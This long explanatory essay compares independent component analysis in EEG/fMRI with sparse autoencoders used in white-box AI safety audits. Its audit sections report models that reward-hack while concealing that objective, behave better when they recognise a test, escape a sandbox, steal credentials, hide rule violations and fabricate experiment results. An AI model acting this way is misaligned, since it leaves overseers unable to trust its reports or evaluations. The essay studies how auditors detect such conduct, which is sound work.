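# Independent component analysis in brain imaging and the reliability of AI model audits

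## What are independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting a set of recordings into the separate signals that make them up. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1990s on brain recordings, mainly from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows changes in blood flow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does a similar job on the numbers inside a large language model. Both methods produce a decomposition, which describes many measurements as a sum of simpler parts, each present to a varying degree. AI researchers would like to use SAEs to check models for dangerous tendencies, so it matters whether the parts are real. Brain researchers have debated whether the parts found by ICA are real for about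 three decades.

### Two microphones in a room

The usual teaching example is a noisy party. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, puts two microphones in a room where music is playing and one person is talking. Sound waves add up, so each microphone records a weighted sum of the music (s₁) and the voice (s₂), with weights that depend on how close it stands to each:

x₁ = a₁s₁ + b₁s₂

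x₂ = a₂s₁ + b₂s₂

Anyone who knew the four weights could solve these equations for the music and the voice at every instant. The analyst has only x₁ and x₂, which many different combinations of weights and sources could produce. ICA narrows the possibilities by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the loudness of the music at some instant gives no information about the loudness of the voice.

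For any number of recordings, the equations become X = AS. Each row of X is one recording, each row of S is one source, and A, the mixing matrix, holds the weights. ICA estimates both A and S from X alone. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the conditions for this to work: the sources must be independent and non-Gaussian (not following the bell-shaped distribution), and in the basic version there must be as many recordings as sources.

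Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced the problem in the 1980s, and Pierre Comon defined it properly in 1994, according to *Imaging Brain Dynamics Using Independent Component Analysis* (Jung, Makeig and colleagues, 2001). Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published a practical algorithm, infomax, in 1995. Makeig, Jung and colleagues extended the method to EEG in *Independent Component Analysis of Electroencephalographic Data* (1996), and McKeown, Makeig and colleagues extended it to fMRI in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components* (1998). Bell and Sejnowski co-authored both papers.

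### What the matrices hold for a brain

| Recording | One row of X | One column of X | One row of S | One column of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | one microphone's recording | one instant | one sound over time | how strongly each microphone picks up that sound |
| EEG | one electrode's voltage over time | one instant | a component's time course | the component's map on the scalp |
| fMRI | one image of the brain | one voxel (a small cube of tissue) | a component's map in the brain | the component's time course |

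EEG closely resembles the party example. The skull and the tissue around it smear electrical activity, so each electrode records a mixture of signals from a wide area of the brain. The currents spread almost instantly, so a weighted sum is a reasonable model of the signal at the scalp.

In fMRI the data matrix is transposed. A scanner takes an image every second or so, and each image has thousands of voxels. ICA looks for maps that are independent of one another across space, and each map has a time course that shows when it was strong or weak. Majeed and Avison (2014), in *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis*, attribute the difference to the shape of the data, since fMRI has many voxels and few time points, while EEG has few channels and many time points. The fMRI version is called spatial ICA and the EEG version temporal ICA. In both, a component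 is one part that ICA finds, which in fMRI is a spatial map together with its time course.

McKeown and colleagues had four people alternate between a mental task and a control task every 40 seconds in six-minute trials. Each of the eight trials produced 144 images, so ICA returned 144 components per trial. In every trial, exactly one component had a time course that closely followed the alternation of the tasks, although nobody had given the algorithm the timing. This was good evidence that ICA could find something real in a scan. The other 143 components in each trial still needed to be explained. Some followed the task only for a while, and some oscillated or drifted slowly.

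### Centre, reduce, whiten, rotate

A typical analysis has four steps.

Centring subtracts the average from each recording.

Reduction uses principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most and ranks them by variance. The analyst keeps the top directions and discards the rest as noise. An fMRI series often has well over a hundred images, more than the plausible number of sources, and without this step ICA would return one component for each image. With it, ICA returns one component for each direction kept. Researchers call the number of components the model order.

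Whitening rescales what is left so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate.

ICA then rotates the whitened data until the outputs are as independent as possible. Only this step is specific to ICA, and a small example shows why the first three steps are not enough.

If two independent sources each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, plotting one against the other puts the points on the four corners of a square, equally often. Mixing the sources squashes the square into a parallelogram. Whitening makes it a square again, but possibly at the wrong angle. If the square comes out turned by 45 degrees, its corners are at (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between them is zero, which is all that whitening requires. Yet the coordinates depend on each other, because whenever the first is 1.41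 the second has to be 0. (Hyvärinen uses the same diamond of points, at a different size, to show that uncorrelated signals need not be independent.) Turning the square another 45 degrees recovers the two sources.

The same holds for any whitened pair z₁ and z₂ and any angle θ. Rotation gives

y₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

y₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

The variance of y₁ is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ, which is 0. These values are the same for every θ, so variances and correlations cannot identify the right angle.

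ICA needs a quantity that does change as the data turn. One candidate is excess kurtosis, which for a signal with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power, minus 3. A Gaussian signal scores 0. The coin scores −2, the lowest value possible, and the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, a common model for sound and natural images, scores 3. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a rule for mixtures of independent sources. With two sources of variance 1, and θ now the angle between the output and the first source, it reads

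kurt(y₁) = cos⁴θ · kurt(s₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(s₂)

At 45 degrees, cos⁴θ and sin⁴θ both equal one quarter, so an equal mixture of two coins scores −1 instead of −2, and an equal mixture of two Laplace signals scores 1.5 instead of 3. Mixing pulls the score towards the Gaussian value of 0, as expected, since sums of independent variables tend towards a bell curve. The algorithm therefore finds the sources by rotating the data until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

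With two Gaussian sources, the formula gives 0 at every angle, and no other measure would find the right one. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) gives a short proof. Two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so the data contain no trace of the original axes. The sources can still be separated if only one of them is Gaussian.

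Kurtosis is still an imperfect measure of non-Gaussianity. Forré constructs a signal that takes only three values, and so looks nothing like a bell curve, but has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0. Infomax and FastICA, the two algorithms that brain researchers use most, usually work with other measures of independence or non-Gaussianity, though the geometry is the same. Some mathematicians have argued that these algorithms select for sparse maps on fMRI data, rather than for independence. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) reject this claim in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*.

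### What ICA cannot fix

Rotating the square of coin flips by 90 degrees maps it onto itself. The sources have swapped places and one has changed sign, but the points are the same, so no calculation on them could detect the difference. Scale is also arbitrary, because doubling one row of S and halving the matching column of A leaves X unchanged. The software therefore sets order, sign and scale by convention. McKeown and colleagues warn that the order of components may vary between repeated analyses of the same data. The label "Component 12" means nothing outside the run that produced it, and anyone comparing two runs has to match up their components first. Because sign is arbitrary, a negative patch on a brain map does not by itself show that activity there went down.

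These ambiguities are harmless once the analyst knows about them, but the algorithm's random starting point can cause a more serious problem. Centring and whitening have exact formulas, but the best rotation generally does not, so the algorithm starts with a random guess and improves it step by step. It can stop at a rotation that is better than all nearby rotations but not the best overall. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, and runs with different seeds can produce components that differ by more than order and sign.

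Hyvärinen distinguishes this problem from ordinary statistical uncertainty. The algorithm might get stuck even with perfect and unlimited data, which can be tested by rerunning it from new starting points. A short recording might also produce a component by chance, even if the algorithm works perfectly, and testing for that takes resampled or fresh data. Concern about these problems led to Icasso, a program that repeats ICA many times and groups the results.

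### A language model's activations

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers. Anyone who has the model can record its activations exactly, for as much text as they want, which gives far more precise and plentiful data than any brain scanner can.

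A network's activations are numbers without stated meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason for not interpreting them one at a time: a single artificial neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. The paper also describes one hypothesis about why, called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more things than it has dimensions, if each is rarely present, by giving each its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. If this is right, PCA is the wrong tool because it can't return more directions than there are dimensions. The basic form of ICA has the same limit. Sharkey and colleagues described SAEs and their close relatives as the most popular answer to the problem at the start of 2025.

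### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one activation list h and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

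The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a constant b and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, z, has one non-negative number per feature, which measures how strongly that feature is active. The second line is the decoder. It rebuilds the list by multiplying each active feature (a column of D) by its number in z, summing the results and adding a constant c. Training minimizes the loss, which has two terms. The first is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, and the second is an optional penalty R on activity, with a weight α that the analyst sets.

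A sparse autoencoder can represent more features than h has dimensions, but only when few of them are active at once. For example, three features in two dimensions can be drawn as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The arrows are the rows of E and the columns of D, and the constants are zero. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, then h is twice the second arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows are −1, 2 and −1. The encoder sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds h exactly. If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder returns a vector with the right direction but half the right length.

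The main types of SAE differ in how they enforce this:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes weak ones down to zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets all the others to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training, and sets any value below it to zero.

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The SAEs had 16,384 features (the dictionary size), of which 64 could be active at a time (the sparsity level, often written L0).

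An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, so that the model had to continue from the rebuilt activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power, because the SAE had missed information that GPT-4 uses.

### Three choices left to the analyst

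Neither method determines how many parts there are. Makeig and colleagues got 14 components because they had 14 channels, and they questioned whether a brain would have exactly as many sources as there are electrodes. In fMRI, the analyst chooses the number of components at the PCA step. In 2014, Majeed and Avison found no agreed way to choose it and noted that many studies used an arbitrary number. With an SAE, the analyst has to set both the dictionary size and the sparsity level. Reconstruction error offers little guidance because a larger dictionary can keep lowering it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, the dictionary would have one feature for every data point, and it would then explain nothing.

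The analyst also has to decide which run to trust, because SAE training, like ICA, starts from random numbers. Gerasimov and colleagues build on earlier findings that changing the seed alone can produce a substantially different set of features. In the first paper to apply ICA to EEG, Makeig and colleagues checked whether separate runs agreed. They trained ICA twice on the same stretch of recording, with different starting weights, learning rates and orders of presentation, and applied both results to another stretch from the same session. Of the 14 best-matching pairs of components, 11 correlated above 0.95 and none below 0.894. This is encouraging, but it comes from two runs on one session with a small number of components. Many later users did not check at all, and Hyvärinen complained in 2013 that papers often reported components without any validation.

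Someone then has to identify each part. In the same EEG recording, Makeig and colleagues identified several components: a slow brain rhythm near 7 cycles per second, eye movements, the 60-cycle hum of the power supply, and two that probably came from scalp muscles. Six others showed brief bursts that they found "not easy to characterize". Because 16,384 features are too many to label by hand, researchers commonly have another language model write the labels and score how well each label predicts when its feature is active, which is called automatic interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis about what the part does in the network that still has to be tested separately.

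## What is a decomposition asked to prove in a safety audit?

A safety audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviours in an AI model, and developers often carry one out before release. Most of the work is black-box testing, in which the auditor gives the model a chance to lie, steal or sabotage something and records what it does. This testing can miss a behaviour that the model has learned to conceal, and it can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would elsewhere. Auditors took up SAEs because white-box methods, which examine the model's activations, might avoid both problems.

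### A model with a planted objective

An auditing method is hard to judge on a real model because nobody knows what hidden objectives it might have. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools.

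So people can uncover a concealed objective in at least one model. The tally alone doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, since a team that reads features can also question the model. The game also works only once, because the teams then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that starts fresh on each run, which let them test one tool at a time.

### Four claims about one model

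Auditors of a real model have no known correct answers to check their findings against. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes what the company believed to be the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. Its conclusions cover the four kinds of claim that an auditor can base on features: that a representation is present, that it caused a behaviour, that it is stronger in one model than in another, and that it is absent. Each kind of claim can be false for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

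| Claim | Wrong dictionary size | Unstable feature | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | One feature merges two concepts, and the model is using the other one | A retrained SAE has no such feature | The feature responds to something else |
| Absent | The dictionary has no room for a rare concept | A retrained SAE would have found it | The feature is there under another name |
| Caused a behaviour | The other half of a merged feature had the effect | The closest match in a retrained SAE has no such effect | Something the label leaves out had the effect |
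| Stronger in one model | Activity moved between two near-duplicates | A retrained SAE gives a different ranking | Something else became stronger |

The audit began by comparing an early snapshot of the model with the finished version. A snapshot is a copy saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trained one SAE on a middle layer of a snapshot, applied it to both versions on the same material, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had changed. A feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" rose more than any other on a set of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and on a test of research sabotage. Features for machine-generated text and for fictional content also rose on some of the tests. Almost nothing changed on documents of the kind used in the model's original training. Anthropic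 concluded that the model had come to represent these tests more strongly as artificial.

This is more convincing because Anthropic measured the features on the honeypot prompts alone, so the features could not simply be reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested. Anthropic also checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. But those are averages over the whole dictionary, so a change in a single feature can still be misleading. Suppose a dictionary is so large that it has two near-duplicate features for fiction, with average activities of 3 and 1 in the early snapshot and 1 and 3 in the finished model. A ranking of the largest increases would show the second feature rising by 2, although their combined activity is 4 both times.

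The claim that a representation is present depends more heavily on the label. Anthropic based its labels on the texts that activate a feature and the output tokens that the feature promotes. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people rewrote some. In the ranking for a test about financial crimes, the feature that rose most is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", a label that a person chose. Sexual role play seems out of place in a story about financial crime, so the feature may respond to role play in general, in which case the label is too narrow.

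The "fake or suspicious content" feature has a similar problem. The tokens it promotes include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and a honeypot is a story about possible misconduct. The feature might therefore be active because the scenario is fake, or because somebody in the scenario may be doing something wrong. A dictionary that is too small could merge the two into one feature, and you couldn't tell from the label which one the model was representing. The features for fiction and machine-generated text don't have this ambiguity, so their rise is better evidence for Anthropic's reading.

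### Turning a feature down

To test causation, Anthropic inhibited features while the model was working. For a feature with direction v, this means replacing the activations h at every token with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. Anthropic did this with ten SAE features that seemed related to tests or fiction, and with four directions that it obtained without an SAE, by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another (for example, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario").

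Without intervention, the model took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts, and its responses to over 80% of them included remarks that it was being tested. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made such remarks much rarer. Inhibiting some of them also produced misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of prompts and usually on 5% or fewer. Anthropic then inhibited ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. This reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions, so strong perturbation alone did not explain the result.

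The evidence is weaker outside the honeypots. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few trials. On the financial-crimes test they stayed at zero. The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 attempts, and Anthropic had tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent. Even so, the rate was below the roughly 11% that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed without any inhibition. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explains part of the model's good behaviour, but not all of it.

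A wrong label could still undermine the causal claim. If "Fake or suspicious content" partly represents suspicion of wrongdoing, inhibiting it might change the model's behaviour by making it less alert to misconduct rather than less aware of tests. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, and considers this unlikely but not excluded. One transcript is evidence against it. With the feature inhibited, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the policy, so it had evidently still noticed the problem. The direction for fictional versus real scenarios, which seems unrelated to misconduct, also increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer conversations.

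### The missing deception feature

Comparing the snapshots revealed no features related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic warned that the experiments were "far from airtight" and that the absence of evidence was not conclusive.

The warning is justified. The method ranks features by how much they changed, so a deception feature that was equally active in both snapshots would not appear near the top. A deception feature might also be in the ranking under an unhelpful label. The feature with the third-largest rise on the honeypots is labelled "Word fragments and partial tokens", which may be accurate or may be what a labelling model writes when it can't find the pattern. The SAE might also not have learned the feature at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features, and their SAEs recovered 9% of them.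 SAEs may recover a larger share from real activations, but if the share is anywhere near that low, failing to find a feature in one dictionary is almost no evidence that the model lacks the representation.

Positive and negative findings need different evidence. When auditors find a feature, they can inspect it, inhibit it and compare it with random features. When they don't find one, their only evidence that it is absent is how often the method finds features known to exist.

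### From features to sentences

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A companion summary, *Overview*, reports that features for concealment and manipulation accompanied incidents in which earlier versions of the model escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment), stole credentials or covered up rule violations. In June, Anthropic wrote that its analyses of a successor, Mythos 5, indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless for a user. In both cases the actions are on record. The white-box analysis adds a claim about what the model represented while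 it acted, and for the Preview that claim depends on the labels.

By September the tool had changed to a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes the activations at one token and describes them in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports NLA results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. An NLA has no dictionary of features, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a dictionary size. But its output is in effect only a label, so a wrong description would completely undermine the claim.

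An AI investigator with access to the NLA looked for places where its descriptions differed from what the model had written. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 claimed that one of its two strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. Anyone could tell without the NLA that this was false, because the model had no way to run code. But the NLA described the tokens in that claim as the model "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the model represented the claim as false. If so, the claim was a fabrication rather than a confused mistake.

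In another case, a simulated user had become dependent on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, and neither it nor the user mentioned grading, yet the NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's visible reasoning included the question of whether the scenario was a role play or a test, which gives the description some independent support.

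Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these cases or the others it grouped with them. The cases can't show how common such states are, because the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot.

According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November and quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since the inhibition experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were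 an attempt to measure this effect. The comparison between models also has a weakness, because each score depends on an investigator, its interpretability tools and a judge. If the tools read the newest model more accurately, its score could rise without any change in awareness.

### Simple probes did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had by then become sceptical of SAEs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on a task that matters for safety and has right answers, which was to detect from a model's activations whether a user's request is harmful. Their point of comparison was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It computes

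score = w · h + b

and flags the request if the score is high enough. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people have already marked as harmful or harmless.

The team used 4,046 requests for training. The hardest test was a separate set of 3,850 requests from other sources, disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage here because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

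The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also found that linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had apparently lost information about harmful intent, so an auditor who searched its dictionary for that information could have concluded that the model contained less of it than it did.

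There are at least two explanations, and Smith and colleagues could not decide between them. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many smaller concepts and the SAE is working as intended. Or the model may have the concept, and the SAE failed to learn it. The team reduced its work on SAEs, citing its own result and negative results from other groups. It did find one use for SAE features, which was to identify irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training requests, such as ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

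Even that advantage may not be unique to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at spotting spurious patterns and poor data, and that adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve performance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also warned that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

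### Searching for something unknown

A probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. The best argument for SAEs is that auditors often don't know this when they start. Smith and colleagues accept this argument. They still favour SAEs for exploring unexplained failures, and give the hidden-objective game as their example.

*AuditBench* tests the argument. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Covering every combination took 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, and could chat with it and use one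 additional tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. With that tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, the target model continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

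SAEs helped in one case, with a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. In another model, which cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE found a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

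A stronger investigator might have made better use of that clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way tools are presented to matter less as agents improve. They also concede that a narrowly trained quirk may be easier to find than a problem that arises more diffusely. The SAE was a public one for the ordinary Llama model and had not been trained on the altered copies, so its dictionary may have had no feature for what was new in them.

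In all the successful runs, the agent used the feature only as a lead for questions, and the model's answers were the evidence. A misleading feature would have wasted some time. The system cards rely more heavily on internal readouts when they use them to infer that a model knew it was lying or suspected a test, because often no answer from the model could confirm the inference.

### How such evidence enters a release decision

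Developers now make these claims in documents that also serve regulators. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and covers its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Outside evaluators test the models under this framework, and their findings contribute to the decision to launch. In a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results.

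In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the white-box analysis appears in a chapter on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. It is meant to catch a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test, so an error there would weaken confidence in the behavioural results as well. People reviewed the behaviours that the investigator flagged, and each was rated on a five-point scale for how informative the decoded state was about the model's motives. Anthropic gives no error rate for the NLA's descriptions here. In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of behavioural failures in cybersecurity evaluations.

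## Are the two methods alike enough for lessons to carry over?

Brain researchers' lessons about ICA apply to audits only if ICA and SAEs work in similar ways. Their stated goals differ, since ICA is designed to find independent parts and an SAE to find rarely active ones. But some researchers think ICA works on brain scans because the parts of a scan are sparse, meaning close to zero almost everywhere. If so, the two methods are closely related.

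### Rectangles on a grid

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, pointed out that nothing in the physics of a scan makes brain maps independent. If each voxel in a map is either on or off, two maps are independent only when

(voxels on in both) / (voxels on in map 1) = (voxels on in map 2) / (all voxels)

The usual defence of ICA was that small maps with little overlap are nearly independent, as the method requires. For example, if two maps each cover 5% of the brain, they are exactly independent when they overlap in 0.25% of it, so two maps with no overlap are close to independent.

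To test whether independence or sparsity mattered, the team drew two maps on a grid of 10,000 pixels, one with a rectangle of 1,500 pixels and the other with a rectangle of 2,000. An overlap of 300 pixels makes the maps independent, because 300/1,500 and 2,000/10,000 are both 0.2. Pixels inside a rectangle had random values around 2, and pixels outside had random values around −1. The team mixed the maps in two different proportions and ran Infomax and FastICA on the mixtures. They then moved the rectangles apart, which makes the maps dependent, and tried values that clustered more tightly around 2.

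| Rectangles | Values inside | Independent? | Infomax and FastICA | A more flexible ICA algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | widely spread | yes | succeeded | – |
| Overlapping | tightly clustered | yes | failed | succeeded |
| Apart | widely spread | no | succeeded | – |
| Apart | tightly clustered | no | succeeded | did less well |

When the values were tightly clustered, the popular algorithms failed on the independent maps and succeeded on the dependent ones. A method for finding independent parts should do the opposite. The flexible algorithm, which estimates the shape of each distribution from the data, behaved as expected here but did poorly on real scans in the team's trials. Infomax and FastICA succeeded at every degree of overlap when the rectangles covered only 4–5% of the grid.

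The team also scanced three volunteers while they watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The visual cortex preserves the layout of what a person sees, so wedges that overlap on the screen activate overlapping areas of the brain. A 40-degree overlap makes the wedges independent within the disk, because each wedge then covers a third of the other, the same share it covers of the whole disk. Other sessions used no overlap or a larger one, and separate scans of each wedge alone showed which voxels it activated. Independence made little or no difference to how well ICA recovered the maps. In most cases, the results improved when the team ran ICA on the whole brain instead of only the area that responded to the disk. Each map is sparser in the whole-brain data because it covers a smaller share of it.

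### The reply

Calhoun and colleagues rebuilt the rectangle simulation in 2013 and blamed the failures on the shape of the distributions. ICA works on all the values in a map, both inside and outside the rectangle. When the values are tightly clustered and the rectangle is medium or large, the combined distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near 0, the same as a Gaussian. With the 2009 team's settings, Infomax and FastICA suit distributions with a single sharp peak, so we should expect them to fail here.

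Calhoun and colleagues generated independent maps with rectangles of four sizes and measured the separation error, which runs from 0 to 1. They count an error below 0.1 as good.

| Rectangles | Share of pixels | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | Infomax | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4–5% | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 15–20% | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
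| Large | 48–50% | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | about 95% | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large rectangles, which are the least sparse. ICA-EBM, an algorithm that adapts to many distributions, separated all four pairs. Infomax also separated the large rectangles (error 0.03) when switched to a setting for flat distributions.

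The 2009 examples support this explanation too. Infomax succeeded on one pair of independent maps and failed on another, although the pairs had the same overlap and sparsity and differed only in the spread of their values. The excess kurtosis of the maps, calculated from the distributions that Daubechies and colleagues used, is about 0.8 and 0.6 where Infomax succeeded and 0.26 and 0.09 where it failed.

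Sparsity and non-Gaussianity are hard to pull apart, however. For a map that is 1 in a share p of the voxels and 0 everywhere else,

excess kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

The formula gives −1.5 if a third of the voxels are on and about 15 if 5% are on, so a sparse map of this kind is always far from Gaussian. It also gives about 15 if 95% are on, because ICA subtracts the average first, which makes a small hole in a full map equivalent to a small patch in an empty one. The very large rectangle is therefore a weaker counterexample than it seems, and Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. The formula also weakens the checkerboard experiment, because running ICA on the whole brain changed the kurtosis of the maps as well as their sparsity.

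In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues presented an example in which ICA separated two supposedly Gaussian components, which should be impossible, and wrongly credited sparsity. Each component was actually a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which is not itself Gaussian. The two components had excess kurtosis values of 3.1 and 3.5.

Daubechies and colleagues showed that the most popular ICA algorithms can fail to separate independent parts and can succeed in separating dependent ones, so a clean-looking component is not evidence of an independent source in the brain. Calhoun and colleagues showed that the failures on rectangles came from a mismatch between the data and the settings, and that other ICA algorithms avoid them. Their new experiments all used synthetic data, so they didn't settle what makes ICA work on real scans.

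Later work often treats independence and sparsity as compatible. *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018), for example, presents an algorithm with separate controls for the two and reports that balancing them carefully improves the results in some simulations.

### From sparse maps to sparse features

The comparison with SAEs does not depend on who was right. Both sides accept that the default algorithms do best on certain distributions, and Calhoun and colleagues add that sharply peaked ones are common in spatial ICA. Daubechies and colleagues show what follows if the distribution is the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, in which a value u has a probability proportional to exp(−α|u|). Suppose that the data are X = AS plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable components are then the ones that minimize

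‖X − AS‖² / (2σ²) + α · (sum of the absolute values in S)

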